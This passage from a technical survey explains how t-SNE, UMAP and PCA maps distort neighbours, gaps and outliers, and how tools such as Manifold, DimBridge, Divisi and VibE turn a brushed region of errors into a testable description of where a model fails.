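If the map places two true neighbours far apart, $P_{ij}$ is large and $Q_{ij}$ is small, so the pair adds a large term to the sum. If it places two unrelated inputs side by side, $P_{ij}$ is tiny and the pair adds little. The formula therefore gives more weight to keeping neighbours together than to keeping unrelated inputs apart.

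The dots usually start in small random positions. During the first 250 or so steps the software multiplies every $P_{ij}$ by 4 or 12, which pulls the dots into tight clumps with empty space between them. The search then settles into one of many possible minima, and another random start may lead to a different one.

### UMAP, and what each map allows an analyst to read

UMAP (McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018) has a similar two-part design. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) describes how it builds a weighted graph linking each input to its near neighbours, then lays out the dots so that linked ones attract each other and unlinked ones repel each other when they come close. The main settings are the number of neighbours, 15 by default, and the minimum distance between dots. UMAP is closely related to t-SNE. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) cites work by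 Böhm and colleagues showing that changing t-SNE's early multiplier produces a spectrum of maps that includes UMAP's.

The table lists what an analyst may conclude from each kind of map.

| On the map | PCA, or one view of a tour | t-SNE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dots close together | Similar in the two drawn directions | Usually fairly similar | Usually fairly similar |
| Two groups far apart | At least that far apart in the full space | Probably different, by an unknown amount | Probably different, by an unknown amount |
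| An empty gap | A real gap in the data | Possibly an artefact | Possibly an artefact |
| No visible outliers | None in the drawn directions | No conclusion | No conclusion |
| Position along an axis | A weighted sum of features | No meaning | No meaning |

Like *Ptolemy* (2026), a tool that arranges data analyses on a map, the table treats near neighbours as the most reliable part of a UMAP plot. *Ptolemy* treats long distances as ordinal only, so two groups on opposite sides can count as unrelated, but not as twice as unrelated as two groups half as far apart. *DRtool* (2025), a program for checking clusters, warns more strongly that both t-SNE and UMAP often show clusters when the data contain none, and that the sizes and positions of clusters can be unreliable.

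### Why t-SNE cannot show how separate two clusters are

Bergam and colleagues explain part of this warning with some short algebra. Adding the same constant $C$ to the squared distance between every two points in any dataset multiplies each exponential in the formula for $P_{j|i}$ by $e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}$. This factor appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The probabilities do not change, nor does the width that matches the chosen perplexity. Since the algorithm uses nothing else from the data, the possible maps are the same.

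In the earlier example the distances were 1, 1 and 3. Adding 1,000 to their squares gives 1,001, 1,001 and 1,009, so the new distances are about 31.64, 31.64 and 31.76. The third companion was three times as far away as the others and is now only 0.4% further away, but its probability is still just under 1%.

The silhouette score, a common measure of how distinct clusters are, shows the size of the change. For one point it is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, where $a$ is the average distance to the point's own cluster and $b$ is the average distance to the nearest other cluster. With $a=1$ and $b=3$ the score is 0.67, and after the shift it is 0.004. Bergam and colleagues prove that for any dataset and any positive fraction, however small, another dataset has identical t-SNE maps but only that fraction of the original's average silhouette score. They built such a dataset for a well-known set of 2,638 blood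 cells, and the two t-SNE maps were nearly indistinguishable. The UMAP maps of the two datasets also looked much alike, although the clusters changed position.

Adding a constant leaves the order of distances unchanged, so every point keeps its nearest neighbours, which are what a t-SNE map shows. The map therefore looks the same whether an island of errors consists of inputs that differ from all others as much as X-rays differ from holiday photographs, or of inputs that are a fraction of a percent closer to one another than to other inputs.

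This property also helps with noise. Random noise spread over very many features adds a similar amount to every squared distance, and t-SNE cancels most of that amount. Bergam and colleagues cite several earlier papers that list this as an advantage of the method. The cancellation helps an analyst who wants to know whether groups exist, but not one who wants to know how distinct they are.

The cancellation also makes the maps unstable when all distances are nearly equal, as they often are in many dimensions. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 equidistant points, changed the squared distances by 1% or less, and got very different t-SNE maps. UMAP was just as unstable on the same data.

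### Outliers and one inserted point

Some failures involve inputs unlike anything else in the data, and t-SNE hides these too. Bergam and colleagues give a point an outlier number $\alpha$ if an empty slab of space separates it from all the others and the slab is $\alpha$ times as wide as the rest of the data (or $\alpha$ wide, if the rest is narrower than 1). They prove that on any t-SNE map of a large dataset the outlier number is at most about 3.3, however extreme the input. In their experiments it seldom exceeded 0.2.

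This happens because the probabilities $P_{j|i}$ in the first formula sum to 1 for every point, so even a remote input is assigned neighbours, and the map must place it near some of them. PCA has no such step and roughly preserves the outlier number. In a sample of 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 fraudulent, PCA kept most of the frauds apart from the rest, while t-SNE mixed them in.

Adding a single point can also erase clusters. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, which t-SNE separated cleanly. When they added one point at the mean of the data, the clusters disappeared from the map. In so many dimensions, two points of the same cluster are about $\sqrt2$ times as far from each other as either is from the cluster's centre. A point near the middle can therefore be the nearest neighbour of almost every other point, and t-SNE then pulls the other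 dots towards it. The PCA map hardly changed. A single added point affected UMAP less than t-SNE, but several changed the shape of UMAP's clusters considerably.

The effect also occurs with real text. When Bergam and colleagues added 220 deliberately placed points to 2,225 BBC news articles about five topics, the silhouette score of the t-SNE map halved, whereas 1,100 distant outliers left the clusters intact. It is unclear how often ordinary data contain such harmful points, but blank images or empty texts are plausible candidates.

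### When real clusters appear

Linderman and Steinerberger (2019) and Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) proved that if the data consist of roughly spherical clusters that are far enough apart, t-SNE draws each as a separate cluster. Bergam and colleagues accept this and call t-SNE provably good at true positives. So for an analyst looking for failures, a large group of inputs quite unlike the rest will probably appear as a separate cluster.

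The conditions are strict, however. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, checked them on seven datasets with known clusters, including photographs of objects and handwritten digits. None of the datasets met the requirement that clusters be well separated, at any value they tried for its adjustable constant. Real clusters are often long or curved, so members at opposite ends are far apart. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so t-SNE may still work on such data, though the theorems don't guarantee it.

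t-SNE can fail to show clusters that are present in the data. Yang and colleagues present five datasets, from space shuttle records to particle physics, in which the neighbour probabilities fall clearly into blocks but the t-SNE map shows no major clusters. On the three smallest, they tried other perplexities and better optimisers. The optimisers often reached a lower divergence without making the clusters visible, while a competing method showed the clusters clearly at a higher divergence. The problem therefore seems to be the divergence that t-SNE minimises.

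Specialists still disagree about how much these distortions matter. Working in single-cell biology, Chari and Pachter (2023) argued that t-SNE and UMAP misrepresent neighbours and clusters so badly that the maps are unreliable for exploration. An abstract from the Lorne Genome Conference (2025) objects that this study, like the field at large, relies mainly on the share of nearest neighbours that a map retains. A map can scramble the order of neighbours within a cell type and still separate the cell types. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), a review by 21 specialists, describes fundamental debates and a lack of clear guidance for users.

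### Whether any plane can keep neighbours together

The trouble might lie in t-SNE and UMAP, or in the plane itself. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, study the second possibility. They describe a dataset as a graph, in which a line joins every two points that are neighbours. A map $\alpha$-preserves the graph if there is a radius $r$ such that

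$$\text{neighbours lie closer than } r,\qquad \text{non-neighbours lie at distance } \alpha r \text{ or more.}$$

With $\alpha=1$, the map shows exactly which points are neighbours, since a circle of radius $r$ around any dot contains its neighbours and no other dots. With $\alpha=0.5$, dots that are not neighbours may be as close as $r/2$, so some of them can lie inside the circle.

To cover every kind of space, Snoeck and colleagues measure dimension by how many small balls it takes to cover a large one. A space has doubling dimension $d$ if $2^d$ balls of half the radius always suffice and $d$ is the smallest whole number for which this holds. A disc in the plane needs seven half-sized discs, so the plane has doubling dimension 3. Their main theorem states that for all but a vanishing fraction of graphs on $n$ points, the dimension must be at least

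$$\frac{\log n-2\log 2}{2\log(8/\alpha)} .$$

The bound grows with $n$, so no fixed number of dimensions is enough for every size of dataset, but it grows very slowly. For 10,000 points and $\alpha=1$ it is $(9.21-1.39)/4.16$, or about 1.9, which does not rule out a plane. It exceeds 3 only above roughly a million points.

The bounds are much stronger for exact recovery in ordinary Euclidean space, such as a flat screen. Most graphs then need at least $n/15-1/4$ dimensions, or about 666 for 10,000 points. This linear growth disappears if $\alpha$ is even slightly below 1.

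Both results concern typical graphs, in which a coin toss decides whether two points are neighbours, so each of 10,000 points has around 5,000 neighbours. The graphs used to make real maps are far sparser, often with 15 or 30 neighbours per point. Snoeck and colleagues have a separate bound for graphs with a fixed number of neighbours per point, which is only 1.6 for 10,000 points with 15 neighbours each. Some graphs, such as long chains, are easy to draw in a plane. The theorems rule out a method that works on all data, but the user has to measure how well a method works on a particular dataset.

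### Counting neighbours, and what scores miss

The simplest measurement is the share of true neighbours that the map keeps. If six of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours in the feature space are also among its ten nearest on the map, the map has kept 60%. The other four of its ten nearest on the map are false neighbours, and the four true neighbours that ended up elsewhere are missing neighbours. False neighbours may create a clump of errors with nothing in common, and missing neighbours may scatter a real region of failure across the map.

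Ordinary maps keep fewer true neighbours than many users would expect. In *Necessary but not Sufficient*, Machado, Behrisch and Telea (2025) measured the share kept on images of digits and on a table of e-mail features. The t-SNE maps kept 44% to 49% of true neighbours and the UMAP maps 40% to 46%. Most of the same maps scored above 0.9 out of 1 on trustworthiness, the usual measure of false neighbours. Both can be true because trustworthiness weighs each false neighbour by its true rank. In a set of 5,000 images, a dot that should have been the 30th nearest but appears as the 20th barely lowers the score.

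The analyst can apply the same count to a brushed selection by looking up each selected point's nearest neighbours in the feature space and checking how many are also inside the brush. If few are, the selected group is probably an artefact of the projection.

A map can have high quality scores and still be wrong, as Machado and colleagues showed by forging maps. They trained one neural network to predict a quality score from the positions of the dots, and a second to move the dots so that the predicted score rose. They ran 480 experiments across six datasets, four projection methods and several scores. Many of the resulting maps were useless, with the dots collapsed into a corner, but still scored high. A few more layout steps spread the dots into rings and dumbbells that look like findings but correspond to nothing in the data, and the scores barely changed. Before this last step, the scores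 for one forged map of handwritten digits changed as follows.

| Score (higher is better) | Ordinary t-SNE map | Forged map |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness (few false neighbours) | 0.951 | 0.935 |
| Continuity (few missing neighbours) | 0.934 | 0.903 |
| Share of true neighbours kept | 0.444 | 0.338 |
| Correlation of distances in the space and on the map | 0.711 | 0.725 |
| Share of dots nearest to the centre of their own digit | 0.804 | 0.515 |

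Machado and colleagues conclude that a low score is a good reason to reject a map, but a high one is not enough to accept it. Scores based on neighbours tended to rise and fall together, and some scores based on distances fell when forging a map raised the others. They therefore recommend using several types of score. They think an ordinary user is unlikely to accidentally produce a bad map that scores well, though a bad starting layout might lead to one.

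These scores can miss false gaps between clusters even when nobody has forged the plot. Ros, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Mind the Gaps*, scattered 3,000 points at random over a flat, almost perfectly thin sheet. PCA drew the sheet correctly, but t-SNE split it into clusters with gaps between them. The t-SNE plot still had a trustworthiness of 0.9999 because nearly every dot had its true neighbours around it. An analyst who brushed one of those clusters would be selecting an arbitrary patch of a continuous sheet.

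Ros, Arleo and Paulovich (2026), in *Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots*, offer a check for this. Their software divides the map into triangles with dots at the corners and compares each triangle's share of the total area with the share that the same three points take up in the full space:

$$D=\frac{A_{\text{map}}-A_{\text{space}}}{\max(A_{\text{map}},A_{\text{space}})} .$$

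A value near 1 means that the map has stretched the triangle, and a value near −1 means that the map has compressed it. When the triangles are coloured by this value, red marks a gap that the projection enlarged. An earlier version of the measure gave 0.001 for PCA and 0.776 for t-SNE on the flat sheet.

An expected group may be absent from the map because the drawing lost it or because the neighbour graph never contained it. To tell which, Van der Hoorn and colleagues compute two numbers for each point from the graph alone. The first is the share of the point's link weight that goes to points with the same label. If a wardrobe's links to other furniture have a total weight of 3 and its links to other goods a total weight of 1, the share is 0.75. When this share is low across the group, no layout of that graph can bring the group together. A high share is not enough to show that the layout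 is the cause, because each wardrobe may be linked to only a few other pieces of furniture, which leaves the group in disconnected fragments. The second number is the fraction of all points with the same label that the point is linked to. If both numbers are high across the group and it is still scattered, the layout is the likely cause. The check needs a label for the group, so it suits a suspected region of failure better than an unknown one.

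### Repeated runs, perturbed data and a linear view

An easy check is to rerun the projection with a different random start. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) reran UMAP on 31 datasets, up to 1,000 times each. Some maps hardly changed, while others changed a great deal. On a simple dataset of circles in three dimensions, the number of apparent clusters and outliers varied from run to run, so two analysts using identical settings could have counted different numbers of clusters.

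Agreement between runs does not prove that a pattern is real either. For points from a single three-dimensional bell curve, which has no clusters, the runs agreed almost perfectly and showed the same dense and sparse patches. These patches came from chance variation in the sample. To expose them, Nylund and colleagues add a little random noise to the data before each run, align the resulting maps and plot each point's median position. Noise of 1% to 5% reduced the false patches and left the quality scores nearly unchanged. More noise often preserved broad structure better but fine neighbourhoods worse. They also draw an ellipse around each point to show how far it moves between runs, so the analyst can see whether a brushed error reliably belongs with its neighbours.

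In *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction*, Hasan, Jo and Fujiwara (2026) resample the points, add noise and add outliers, and track the quality scores as the changes grow. t-SNE scored well on the original data but could degrade substantially under some of the changes. A method that withstands noise may still be sensitive to resampling, so each kind of change needs its own test. Hasan and colleagues treat a pattern that persists as additional support for an interpretation, and a pattern that breaks up as a reason to look at the original space. A pattern that persists is not necessarily meaningful, and a stronger test for a region of failure is whether the model also fails on new examples of the same kind.

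A linear view can help check a nonlinear map, because a gap in a linear projection is a gap in the data. *Casting Multiple Shadows* pairs a t-SNE-style map with a tour of linear projections for this reason. *Say 👋 to dtour*, which introduces the tool, compares a UMAP map of 276,000 cells from the developing mouse brain with a tour of the first eight PCA components. Some of the map's clusters were visible in the linear views, but UMAP had exaggerated others. A cluster that no linear view separates may still be real, because one curved group can wind around another. The analyst then has to compare distances in the full space.

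### How scientists read these maps

Cashman and colleagues also read 71 papers closely, 20 each from biology and chemistry, 17 from business and 14 from physics, and recorded what the authors concluded from their maps. In 46 papers the authors compared several clusters, often by the distances between them, and in 34 they gave meaning to whole regions or axes of the map. They discussed outliers in only five. Cashman and colleagues found that misinterpretations were common, especially of distances and axes.

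These counts do not measure mistakes, because business and physics papers mostly used PCA, where the axes have a meaning and long distances in the plot reflect real distances in the data. Biology and chemistry papers leaned more towards t-SNE and UMAP. Of all 71 papers, 89% drew axes around their plots. The sample was small and included only papers with more than five citations whose text was easy to obtain, so it cannot give a rate for science as a whole.

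A project to sequence the genomes of a million volunteers in the United States published a much-criticised UMAP map of the genomes, coloured by the volunteers' self-reported race. The islands on the map looked like sharply separate groups. According to Nylund and colleagues, critics objected that the map falsely implied that race is biologically determined, and the apparent sharp separation came from UMAP.

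Cashman and colleagues noticed that many papers in single-cell genomics used the map to collect hypotheses, then tested those hypotheses by other means. This is safer than drawing conclusions directly from the map, as papers in other fields did.

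## From a brushed region to a description of the failing inputs

A brushed region is only a list of points that an analyst circled on a plot. Before anyone can test for the failure on other data or warn users about it, the analyst has to describe those points in terms that also apply to inputs outside the plot. When the data have named features, the description can be an exact rule, but for images and text it is usually a phrase, and people may disagree about which inputs fit it.

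### Writing a rule and varying its parts

In this invented example, a city has cameras at its pedestrian crossings, and a model predicts from each picture whether anyone is waiting to cross. The city has 10,000 labelled held-out records, each with a picture, the time, the day of the week, the weather and the camera number. The model is wrong on 500 of them, or 5%.

The analyst projects the pictures' representations onto a plane and colours the errors red. One patch looks redder than its surroundings, so the analyst draws a loop around it. The loop contains 600 records, of which 120 (20%) are errors. The analyst then compares these 600 records with the full set, one feature at a time.

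| Feature | Share of the patch | Share of all records | Divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 75% | 15% | 1.30 |
| Night | 70% | 20% | 0.84 |
| Weekend | 30% | 28% | 0.001 |

The last column is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure that t-SNE minimises, applied here to a single feature:

$$D=\sum_v p(v)\log_2\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Here $p(v)$ is the share of the patch with value $v$, and $q(v)$ is the share of all records with that value. For night, this gives $0.7\log_2(0.7/0.2)+0.3\log_2(0.3/0.8)$, or 0.84. A feature with the same distribution in both sets scores 0, so sorting by divergence puts the features that most distinguish the patch at the top. An analyst can also compare the patch with the 9,400 unselected records. The differences grow a little, because only 17% of those records are from the night and 11% from rainy weather, but the divergence becomes infinite if some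 value occurs only in the patch.

Features with many values need extra care because their divergence can be high by chance. If the city has 500 cameras with 20 records each, even a random sample of 600 records would have a divergence of more than half a bit for the camera number.

A feature's high divergence also doesn't show that it is related to the errors. The map places similar pictures together, so almost any patch differs from the full set in some features, even a patch where the model is always right. The analyst therefore writes a rule from the top two features, "night and rain", and applies it to all 10,000 records.

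| Records | Number | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night, rain | 500 | 110 | 22% |
| Night, dry | 1,500 | 60 | 4% |
| Day, rain | 1,000 | 45 | 4.5% |
| Day, dry | 7,000 | 285 | 4.1% |

The next step is to remove each condition from the rule in turn. Without "rain", the rule covers all 2,000 night records, with an error rate of 8.5%. Without "night", it covers all 1,500 rainy records, with an error rate of 10.3%. Both rates are high only because they include the 500 rainy-night records. On dry nights and rainy days, the model does about as well as on dry days, so neither feature alone explains the failure. One guess is that headlights reflecting off the wet road make the combination hard, but these error rates cannot confirm it.

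The rule also corrects the brushed selection. Suppose that 400 of the 600 circled records are rainy-night records, 90 of them errors. The rule drops the other 200 records and adds 100 rainy-night records from elsewhere on the map. The model is wrong on 20 of those 100, which is a good sign that the weather and the hour matter more than the position on the map. The 200 dropped records have an error rate of 15% (30 errors), while similar records outside the loop have a rate of about 4%, probably because the analyst drew the loop to include errors. This may also have inflated the rule's 22% error rate, so the rule still needs a test on fresh data.

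### Manifold: comparing feature distributions

*Manifold* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool built at Uber that supports these steps. It uses only a model's inputs and outputs, so it works with any type of model. For each class, it plots one model's score against another's, and the sign of each score shows whether that model predicted the class. Examples on which the two models confidently disagree therefore lie far from the origin in two of the four quadrants. The user draws a loop around some of these examples, and the other plots highlight them. A second view compares their features with those of each class.

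In one case study, a data scientist trained 12 models to tell which of three horror writers wrote a passage. She selected the passages that the best model confidently but wrongly attributed to H. P. Lovecraft and that another model got right. Their most frequent word was "old", which is also very common in Lovecraft's own passages. This suggested removing the word or giving it less weight, but the case study ends before anyone retrains the model.

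In another case, a user predicting hourly bicycle rentals compared the hours for which the two best models both predicted too many rentals with those for which both predicted too few. Hour of the day, temperature and wind speed differed most between the two groups, while month, weather and season differed little. The user built new features from these differences and reduced the error, measured on a logarithmic scale, from 0.357 to 0.341. The final model also combined several models, so the new features may not account for all of the improvement. Zhang and colleagues warn that a feature that distinguishes the failing examples may not be the cause of the failure.

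Li (2019), in *Manifold*, describes the version that teams at Uber went on to use, which has three stages:

- Compare: the tool clusters the examples by how well the models did on them and shows each model's performance on each cluster.
- Slice: the user picks the clusters to examine.
- Attribute: the tool shows histograms of the features in the chosen clusters and ranks the features by how much their distributions differ.

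Uber's food delivery team used the first stage on a model of delivery times. Some extra features had barely changed the model's overall performance but helped slightly on the cluster that the old model had predicted worst, so the team considered them worth keeping.

With clustering by performance, the user doesn't have to choose a feature space or a projection, but unrelated failures get mixed together. In the crossing example, it would put all 500 errors together, and 285 of them happened on dry days. Only 34% of the errors happened at night and 31% in rain, so the divergences are 0.08 and 0.12 bits, about a tenth of what they were in the brushed patch. Differences that small could easily go unnoticed among hundreds of features.

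The choice of what to compare matters as much as the ranking. Uber's safety team wanted to know why a model that flags trips likely to involve an incident missed some incidents. They compared the incidents it caught with those it missed and found that the missed ones had low values in several features. They then compared trips with and without incidents and found that most trips without incidents had low values in the same features. The model relied on these features so heavily that it classified any trip with low values as safe. The team could look for features that separate the missed incidents from ordinary trips, or train a separate model for trips with low values. The first comparison alone would not have led them to either remedy.

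### DimBridge: from a loop to ranges

In the crossing example the analyst wrote the rule by hand. *DimBridge* (Montambault, Appleby and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that proposes one. The user draws a loop on a projection, and the software returns a rule made of ranges, such as "temperature between 2 and 8 degrees and humidity above 90%". It then plots the data on only the features in the rule, and the user can drag the ends of each range to see which points enter or leave.

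To find the ranges quickly, the software gives each example $x$ a score between 0 and 1:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{1+\sum_j |a_j(x_j-\mu_j)|^b}$$

For each feature $j$, $\mu_j$ is the middle of the range and $1/a_j$ is half its width, while $b$ sets how sharply the score falls at the edges. An example in the middle of every range scores 1, and moving it to the edge of one range lowers its score to 0.5. The software adjusts the ranges until selected examples score close to 1 and all others close to 0, with a penalty for large values of $a_j$. The penalty pushes some $a_j$ to zero, which makes those ranges infinitely wide and removes their features from the rule.

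DimBridge colours points purple if they are in the loop and satisfy the rule, red if they only satisfy the rule, and blue if they are only in the loop. The crossing example would have 400 purple, 100 red and 200 blue points. Montambault and colleagues treat the mismatches as a sign of how well a rule in the original features can explain the perceived group. Mismatches can come from distortion in the projection, but also from a carelessly drawn loop. When they circled a cluster of computer-generated animal pictures, the rule described large, spotted animals with distinct facial expressions, which turned out to be cheetahs. Most of the red points near the loop were cheetahs too, so the loop was slightly too small.

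The user can also compare one patch with another instead of with all the data. For patches of kittens and puppies, the rule showed that both contained small animals, but the kittens had whiskers and the puppies had bigger ears. To describe failures, it is natural to compare a patch with many errors with a neighbouring patch with few.

DimBridge searches for a rule that matches the loop, not one that captures the errors. In the crossing example, a perfect match would include the 200 records the analyst circled by mistake. The tool is therefore useful for suggesting features to try, but the analyst still has to compute the error rate and vary the rule.

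### Divisi: searching for rules directly

Another approach needs no loop and searches for rules that describe inputs with high error rates. Sivaraman, Li and Perer (2025) do this in *Divisi*, a tool that runs inside a programming notebook. The search is difficult because there are so many possible rules. With 100 binary features, there are more than 1.3 million rules of up to three features.

Divisi draws a sample of records, 100 by default, and considers only rules that fit at least one of them. For each sampled record, it scores every one-feature rule that fits, keeps the best 50 on each ranking function, extends these by a second feature, and then does the same for a third. It discards any rule that covers less than 1% of the data. The approach works because a sample of $n$ records contains at least one member of a group that makes up a fraction $m$ of the data with probability

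$$1-(1-m)^n .$$

Rainy nights are 5% of the crossing records, so 100 random draws include at least one with probability 99.4%. If the user samples only from the errors, 22% of which are from rainy nights, 20 draws include one with probability 99%. These probabilities do not depend on the size of the dataset. On 200,000 restaurant and business reviews with 2,000 features, Divisi was up to about 100 times faster than an exhaustive search. However, Divisi may miss small groups, since 100 random draws include a member of a group that makes up 1% of the data only 63% of the time.

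Users can rank the rules by several measures, and the list reorders as soon as they change the weights. Ranking by error rate puts severe failures near the top, while ranking by coverage, the share of all errors that a rule includes, puts common ones there. A third measure, the interaction effect, is the error rate of a rule divided by the highest error rate of any rule made from only some of its conditions. For "night and rain" it is 22% divided by 10.3%, or 2.1, so the combination matters. Adding "weekend" might give 31 errors in 140 records, or 22.1%, for an interaction effect of 1.01, so the extra condition would add almost nothing.

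Clicking on a part of a rule switches it off, which automates the last step of the crossing example. Sivaraman and colleagues used this on about 38,000 prompts, each with two answers from language models and labels for whether the answers were safe. They grouped the words in the prompts into 5,000 clusters and used the presence of each cluster as a feature. Searching the 75,000 training examples took about six seconds. One of the top rules combined words like "enforcement" and "personnel" with words like "law". Both answers were unsafe for 84% of the prompts that fitted this rule, many of which were about evading the authorities. The figure was 80% for the "enforcement" words alone and 52% for the "law" words alone, so a rule with only the "enforcement" words does nearly as well.

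Because many rules describe almost the same records, Divisi also draws a t-SNE map of the data and marks which records each chosen rule covers. In the prompt data, one corner of the map contained requests for people's addresses. For 29% of these, one answer was safe and the other unsafe, compared with 15.9% of prompts overall. On the map, prompts containing "try" or "trying" overlapped with this corner, and among prompts covered by both rules, the share exceeded 38%. The user can also start from a brushed region by drawing a loop on the map and searching for rules that describe the points inside it.

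Sivaraman and colleagues watched 13 data scientists think aloud as they each used the tool for about an hour on a survey of 129,880 airline passengers. In one task, participants looked for kinds of passengers whose satisfaction was predicted wrongly by a model with an error rate of only 4.8%. Eight noticed that the model often erred on customers outside the loyalty programme, and seven that it often erred on people who gave several neutral ratings. In a separate task about dissatisfied passengers, four participants had expected flight delays to matter, but delays rarely appeared among the top rules.

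Nine of the 13 participants used the map, mostly those with more experience of this kind of analysis. Six of the nine used it to drop rules that covered the same passengers. One said that without the map they would have thought their groups were representative, but it showed them how many errors their rules still missed. Six of all 13 found the map hard to understand at first, and five wondered whether some features appeared in the rules by chance.

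The study shows how people work with such a tool, but it had no comparison tool and no known failure to find, so it doesn't show whether they find more real failures with it. The results also depend on how the features were prepared. Divisi needs features with a limited number of values, so the researchers had reduced the passengers' five-point ratings to "not satisfied", "neutral" and "satisfied". Four participants thought rules containing "neutral" were of little practical use.

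### Describing groups of images and texts

If nobody had recorded the weather at the crossings, no search over features could have found "rain". The analyst would have to open the circled pictures and notice the wet roads. People do this well for a few dozen pictures with an obvious theme, but it is slow, and their descriptions may be inaccurate. For *VibE*, Yuan, Walker and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven engineers who build computer vision models. One said they spent an hour or two picking out images with particular facial features by hand. The engineers seldom checked their guesses about the cause of a failure and often went straight to changing the model or the data.

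VibE, the tool that Yuan and colleagues built at Apple, uses language models to write the descriptions. It places the images on a UMAP plot of their CLIP representations, colours them by error and groups them into clusters. A locally run model captions every image, and GPT-4 summarises the captions in each cluster in up to 15 words. GPT-4 also receives the captions of the ten images on which the vision model did worst and the ten on which it did best, and proposes ten phrases that describe the worst ten better than the best ten. VibE ranks these phrases by how well their CLIP similarity to the images separates the two sets. Because the same 20 images are used to suggest and rank the phrases, a high rank is weak evidence that a phrase describes the model's failures in general.

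A VibE user can search all the data by typing a phrase instead of applying a rule. VibE returns the images closest to the phrase in CLIP's space, and the user can compare the errors on these images with those on the cluster or the whole dataset. The set of matching images depends on a similarity threshold that the user chooses, so it has no exact boundary, unlike the set selected by a rule such as "night and rain".

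A cluster and the phrase used to describe it can cover different inputs. One engineer studied a model that generates new views of an object from a single photograph. The model did badly on a cluster of containers, and VibE's suggestions led the engineer to search for "objects with holes or cutouts". Few of the results were in the cluster. A search for "plant container with hole" returned 22 objects, only 7 of them in the cluster. Without those 7, the model did not do significantly worse on the rest of the cluster than on the whole dataset. The cluster therefore included containers on which the model did not do clearly worse than usual, and left out 15 objects that matched the phrase.

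In the second case, the phrase "fruit in market" described 77 of the 109 images in the cluster on which an object detector did worst. The detector did not do significantly worse than average on the other 32. Inspecting the images revealed that the labels sometimes outlined each banana and sometimes the whole bunch, so part of the apparent failure came from inconsistent labels.

The model in the third case reconstructs pictures of faces. VibE summarised its worst cluster as people with headscarves and glasses. Most of the pictures were of one woman giving speeches at different events, so "this particular woman" would have described the cluster just as well. The engineer searched all 19,867 faces for "headscarf, hat" and for "glasses". Both sets had significantly higher errors than average, which supports the broader description.

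These tests depend on how accurate the search is. Yuan and colleagues found that CLIP handles negation and numbers poorly, so searches such as "not wearing hat" or "two bananas" do not work well. A search for "makeup" in the face dataset returned mostly women. Some descriptions, such as "people in various clothing", were too vague to use.

One later method, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), tries to get more useful descriptions by changing what the images are grouped by. The representation of a dog photograph mostly reflects the dog, so clusters tend to follow the objects. The method therefore subtracts the average representation of all dog photographs from each one, which shifts the emphasis to the surroundings. It then clusters the results and has a model describe a collage from each cluster in five words, ranked by importance.

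For language models, *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) first has a model explain each failed answer separately. The model then sorts the explanations into named types and counts them, with instructions to avoid generic types. For each cluster of failures, *ProbeLLM* (2026) gives a model the most central cases and some cases at the edge, each paired with the most similar input that the tested model handled correctly. These pairs indicate where the failure stops, as the rows for dry nights and rainy days did in the crossing example. A model that saw only rainy-night errors could not tell that dry nights were fine.

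Other methods start with descriptions and then find the inputs that fit them. *FailureAtlas* (2025) argues that clusters in a representation often lack coherence because the representation mixes several properties, and contrasts them with methods that first tag each input with attributes and then group inputs by tag. *FailureAtlas* tests models that generate images, where researchers can write new prompts to probe a suspected weakness instead of relying on a fixed dataset. In *GH-ESD* (2025), a language model writes hypotheses about failures, with images as evidence. A second model then finds the objects in the data that fit each hypothesis, and a statistical check compares the errors. These methods rely less on the plot and are more likely to miss a failure that no one, including the language model, thought to propose.

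A person can also label which inputs belong to a group that is hard to describe in words. In their study of toxic comments, Zhang and colleagues had software select the comments whose group membership it predicted with the least confidence and request labels for those. For several groups, this was nearly as accurate as using every membership label but needed only 2% to 10% of them.

### When the description is too broad or too narrow

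A phrase can describe every selected image correctly and still be the wrong description of the failure. Suppose a language model proposes one of three phrases for the selected images from the crossings, and someone then finds all the records that fit each phrase.

| Description | Records | Errors | Error rate | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A street at night | 2,000 | 170 | 8.5% | 34% | 0.09 |
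| A rainy street at night | 500 | 110 | 22% | 22% | 0.28 |
| A bus on a rainy street at night | 40 | 10 | 25% | 2% | 0.33 |

The last two columns follow *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025). Coverage means the same as in Divisi, and the error ratio is the number of wrong answers that fit the description divided by the number of right answers that fit it. The first phrase covers the most errors but would also warn people about 1,500 dry-night records that the model handles normally. The third has the highest error ratio but misses nearly all the errors. Stringham and colleagues give "complex problem solving" as an example of a description that might cover many errors but be too broad to act on.

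How high the ratio should be depends on the use. Their threshold for a pattern worth teaching to users was 0.5, or one wrong answer in three. Rainy nights fall below this, although the model's error rate on them is more than four times its average. A city using the model to detect pedestrians would probably still want to know about them.

Stringham and colleagues tested how well automatic methods recover such descriptions, using test questions already labelled by, for example, school subject or the skill a maths problem requires. They counted a label as a true failure pattern if a language model got at least a third of the questions with that label wrong. Several methods then generated descriptions from the model's errors, and another model scored how well these matched the true patterns, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect).

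The simplest method showed GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asked what they had in common. It scored between 2.9 and 4.5 across seven combinations of model and test. IntegrAI, a method by Mozannar and colleagues, clusters representations, describes each cluster and revises the description using similar examples from outside it. It never scored above 3.25, so the clustering may have lowered its scores more than the revision raised them. Descriptions with a score of 3 often omit key aspects of the pattern and can mislead. The top score of 4.5 came from a set of maths questions where all five subjects counted as failures, so a method only had to name the subjects it saw. The scores also measure only whether the descriptions included the true patterns, so adding false ones did not lower a method's score.

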